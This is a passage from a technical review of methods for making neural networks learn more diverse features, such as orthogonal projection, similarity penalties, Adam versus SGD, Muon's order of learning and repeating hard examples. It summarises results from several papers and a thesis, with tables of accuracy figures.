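Applying the projection to each matrix separately matters. In the thesis's experiments, the networks did not learn the vehicle when the gradients and singular vectors were flattened into long vectors before projection. In a space with that many dimensions, a new direction can be perpendicular to the old ones without changing what any layer responds to.

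The method did not work in larger networks. The thesis describes an experiment in which ResNet-18 networks were trained on small versions of the ImageNet photographs, and a linear classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was then fitted on their combined features.

| Networks | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 29.8 |
| Ensemble with projection | 30.4 |
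| Ensemble with a similarity penalty | 35.7 |

Projection barely improved on training several networks from different random weights, probably because perpendicular weights can compute the same feature. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they compute the same feature if the two units that feed them are also swapped. The thesis measured which examples each layer represents as similar, and by this measure the projected networks were no more diverse than ordinary ones.

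The similarity penalty in the last row uses this measure directly. It compares a layer's table of similarities between examples with the corresponding table from an earlier network, and adds a term to the loss that measures how alike the two tables are. Reordering the units doesn't change the table, so the network can't reduce the penalty that way.

Even this failed for language models. The thesis trained small transformers on children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Ordinary ensembles had a loss of 7.68, and twelve variants of the similarity penalty and other diversity methods had losses between 7.65 and 7.72, which is no clear improvement. The similarity penalty made the networks' internal representations less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed as similar as before, so the networks had satisfied the penalty without learning to predict differently.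 The test may also have been too hard to reveal much, since a loss of 7.68, if measured with natural logarithms, is the same as guessing uniformly among about 2,200 tokens.

### Adam and the weaker feature

Changing the optimiser changes how fast a network learns along each direction, but doesn't stop it from learning along any of them. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on two-layer ReLU networks. Adam divides the average of each weight's recent gradients by their typical size. Without averaging over past steps, this leaves only the sign of each gradient, and the method becomes sign descent. If the gradient for two weights is (10, 1), gradient descent changes the first weight ten times as much as the second, while sign descent changes both by the same amount.

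Their artificial data have one cluster of negative examples and two of positive examples. In one simulation, the negative cluster is centred on (−0.375, 0) and the positive clusters on (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone separates most of the examples, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster and so uses both coordinates.

They prove that under gradient flow, every unit's input weights turn towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the network predicts "positive" when x₁ > 0. Its weights have rank one. Under sign descent, the units with positive output weights turn towards (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on where they start, and the others turn towards (−1, 0). The weights then have rank two, and the prediction is positive when

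3x₁ + |x₂| > 0

If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1, the straight boundary misclassifies about 0.62 per cent of examples and the bent one about 0.07 per cent. Adam was 0.55 percentage points more accurate in the simulation, which matches this difference. The gap was between 0.2 and 0.6 points in other versions of the task, so using the neglected coordinate improved accuracy only slightly here.

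The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss, so examples that the network already classifies correctly continue to affect the weight updates. The experiments gave similar boundaries with an ordinary classification loss and Adam, which averages gradients across steps.

The gap was much larger in tests with shortcuts. Vasudeva and colleagues put a small patch on MNIST images, red for the digit 0 and green for 1 and 2, and reversed the colours in the test images. A network trained with SGD scored 66.6 per cent and one trained with Adam scored 86 per cent. They also trained ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR images in which the digit matched the label 95 per cent of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0 and 84.7 per cent. The network trained with Adam had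 therefore learned more about the vehicle in the CIFAR image, but its original predictions still depended mostly on the digit.

On the four standard shortcut benchmarks, the results were mixed.

| Benchmark | Worst group, SGD (%) | Worst group, Adam (%) | Average, SGD (%) | Average, Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 72.0 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Hair colour | 67.6 | 68.2 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
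| Relation between two sentences | 54.4 | 67.2 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| Toxic comments | 43.7 | 69.6 | 73.0 | 83.7 |

On the two image benchmarks, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On toxic comments, SGD also had a much lower average, so it may simply have trained the network badly. The sentence benchmark provides the best evidence, because the averages are close and the worst group still improved by almost 13 points.

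### Muon and the order of learning

Muon goes further than Adam by equalising whole directions instead of single weights. If the gradient, averaged over recent steps, has the singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, the update is

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

All the nonzero singular values of the step become one, so the weakest direction in the gradient changes the weights as much as the strongest. Muon approximates this with a few matrix multiplications, because computing the singular value decomposition at every step would take too long.

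*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the two orders of learning in a linear network. In the earlier example with strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent learned the strong direction almost completely before the weak one. With exact orthogonalisation and no averaging, the two weights b and c along each direction grow at a constant rate of one, whatever the error. They start near zero, so their product is t² until it reaches its target. Both directions therefore reach 1 at time 1, when the weak one is fully learned, and the strong one reaches 4 at time 2.

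The effective rank of the network's input-output map also changes differently. Under gradient descent, it stays near 1 before rising to 1.65. Under the orthogonalised update, it starts at 2 and falls to 1.65 as the strong direction outgrows the weaker one, so the network never goes through a stage where it has learned only the simplest part of the solution.

Xu and colleagues found that Muon's weight changes also stay mostly in a small subspace. This is compatible with learning all directions at once, because orthogonalising a gradient of rank K gives a step of rank K with the same input and output directions. Muon changes how fast each direction in the subspace is learned, but not the subspace itself. Real gradients have only approximately rank K, so this holds less exactly for them.

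Learning all features at once can help or hurt when one of them is a shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, whose position revealed the label. SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than Muon did. At the end of training, the SGD network relied more on the digit and the Muon network more on the pixel. On images without the pixel, SGD did better if the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon did better if it had been bright.

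This explains why the experiments with Adam seem to support the opposite conclusion. Gradient descent tends to learn the stronger feature, whether or not it is the one people want. SGD neglected the digit's shape when the coloured patch was stronger, and neglected the faint pixel because it was weaker than the digit. The comparison overstates how well all the optimisers perform, since it uses each network's best accuracy during training, which can only be identified with test images that lack the shortcut.

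Muon's other drawback is that it can miss a simple solution that also covers cases missing from the training data. In one task, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven encodings and had to produce the same four outputs through seven output layers. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of encoding and output layer. With SGD, the network also worked on the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the rank of the task. With the exact orthogonalised update, the network learned the 14 pairings equally well but failed on the rest, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

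A two-layer transformer behaved similarly. It was trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. With SGD, it could then count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it did poorly. Presenting the training examples in a planned order didn't help Muon, while making it learn the weights in stages did. This is good evidence that the order of learning causes the difference, although the experiment left out only one step size.

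Networks trained with Muon also failed to learn the vehicle features in the MNIST-CIFAR experiments of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, even though Muon gives weak directions more weight. A possible reason is that with two classes, the gradient is close to rank one. The digit and any vehicle features the network can easily detect then share a single direction, so Muon has little to equalise.

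### Repeating the hard examples

Changing the training data can also change how quickly a model learns features. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) start from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. SAM often improves predictions on new data, and they argue that this is partly because it learns features at more even speeds.

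Their theory covers a simplified attention model. While the model learns a feature of strength λ, the relevant weight v grows according to

gradient descent: v′ = λ²v²

SAM: v′ = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v

where ρ is the distance to the nearby point. They prove that the learning times of different features are more even under SAM, but the proven effect can be tiny. Take strengths 2 and 1, with v growing from 0.1 to λ^(−1/3). Gradient descent takes 4.12 times as long to learn the weak feature as the strong one. With ρ at nine tenths of the largest value that the theorem allows, SAM takes 4.05 times as long. The ratio can't fall below 4 in this formula, because the SAM term contains λ² too. SAM also slows down both features. In simulations of the full model, the features did appear at more even intervals.

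For a language model with 2.7 billion weights, a version of SAM designed for such models took about six times as long as AdamW, a standard form of Adam, and used twice as much memory. Gangavarapu and colleagues therefore tried to get the same benefit by changing the training data. They trained a small language model, with 70 million weights, for a third of a pass through 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They recorded its loss on each problem at five points and split the problems into two groups. About 38 per cent had a persistently high loss, and they included these more often than the rest in the training data for larger models.

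They used LoRA to fine-tune four language models from 2023 to 2025, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose by up to 18 per cent in relative terms, and all four models improved with both AdamW and Muon. The weakest models gained most. Repeating the same number of random problems made little difference, so the gain doesn't come from longer training. Repeating easy problems made the models worse.

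These results show that hard examples are worth repeating, but they are only indirect evidence about features. Gangavarapu and colleagues did not measure which features the language models learned, and extra training on difficult problems could raise test scores without changing simplicity bias.

The method also needs examples that the simple feature doesn't explain. If a shortcut predicts every label, as the digit does in MNIST-CIFAR, the network soon has a low loss on all the examples, and none stands out as hard for lacking the shortcut. Giving hard cases more weight doesn't always help either. In the thesis, increasing the weight of tokens that earlier language models had predicted badly produced ensembles that were no better than ordinary ones.

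### Cost and scale

The methods differ greatly in cost and in the size of the networks for which they have worked.

| Method | Main extra cost | Largest setting with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| OrthoP | A second training run, and two models to run | Small networks on frozen image features |
| Projection in every layer | A full training run per round | Four-layer network on MNIST-CIFAR |
| Similarity penalty | Several training runs, with an extra pass through an earlier network at each step | ResNet-18 on small ImageNet photographs |
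| Adam instead of SGD | Two stored averages per weight | BERT, a 2018 language model, on sentence pairs |
| SGD instead of Muon | Slower training | Two-layer transformer on counting |
| Repeating hard examples | A short run of a tiny model, and more training steps | Language models with up to 2.7 billion weights |

Small experiments test the explanation most directly, because researchers could check which feature a network used. Returning to SGD to recover its order of learning isn't yet practical for large language models, because training them with SGD is often unstable. Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether Muon's drawbacks persist at that scale.
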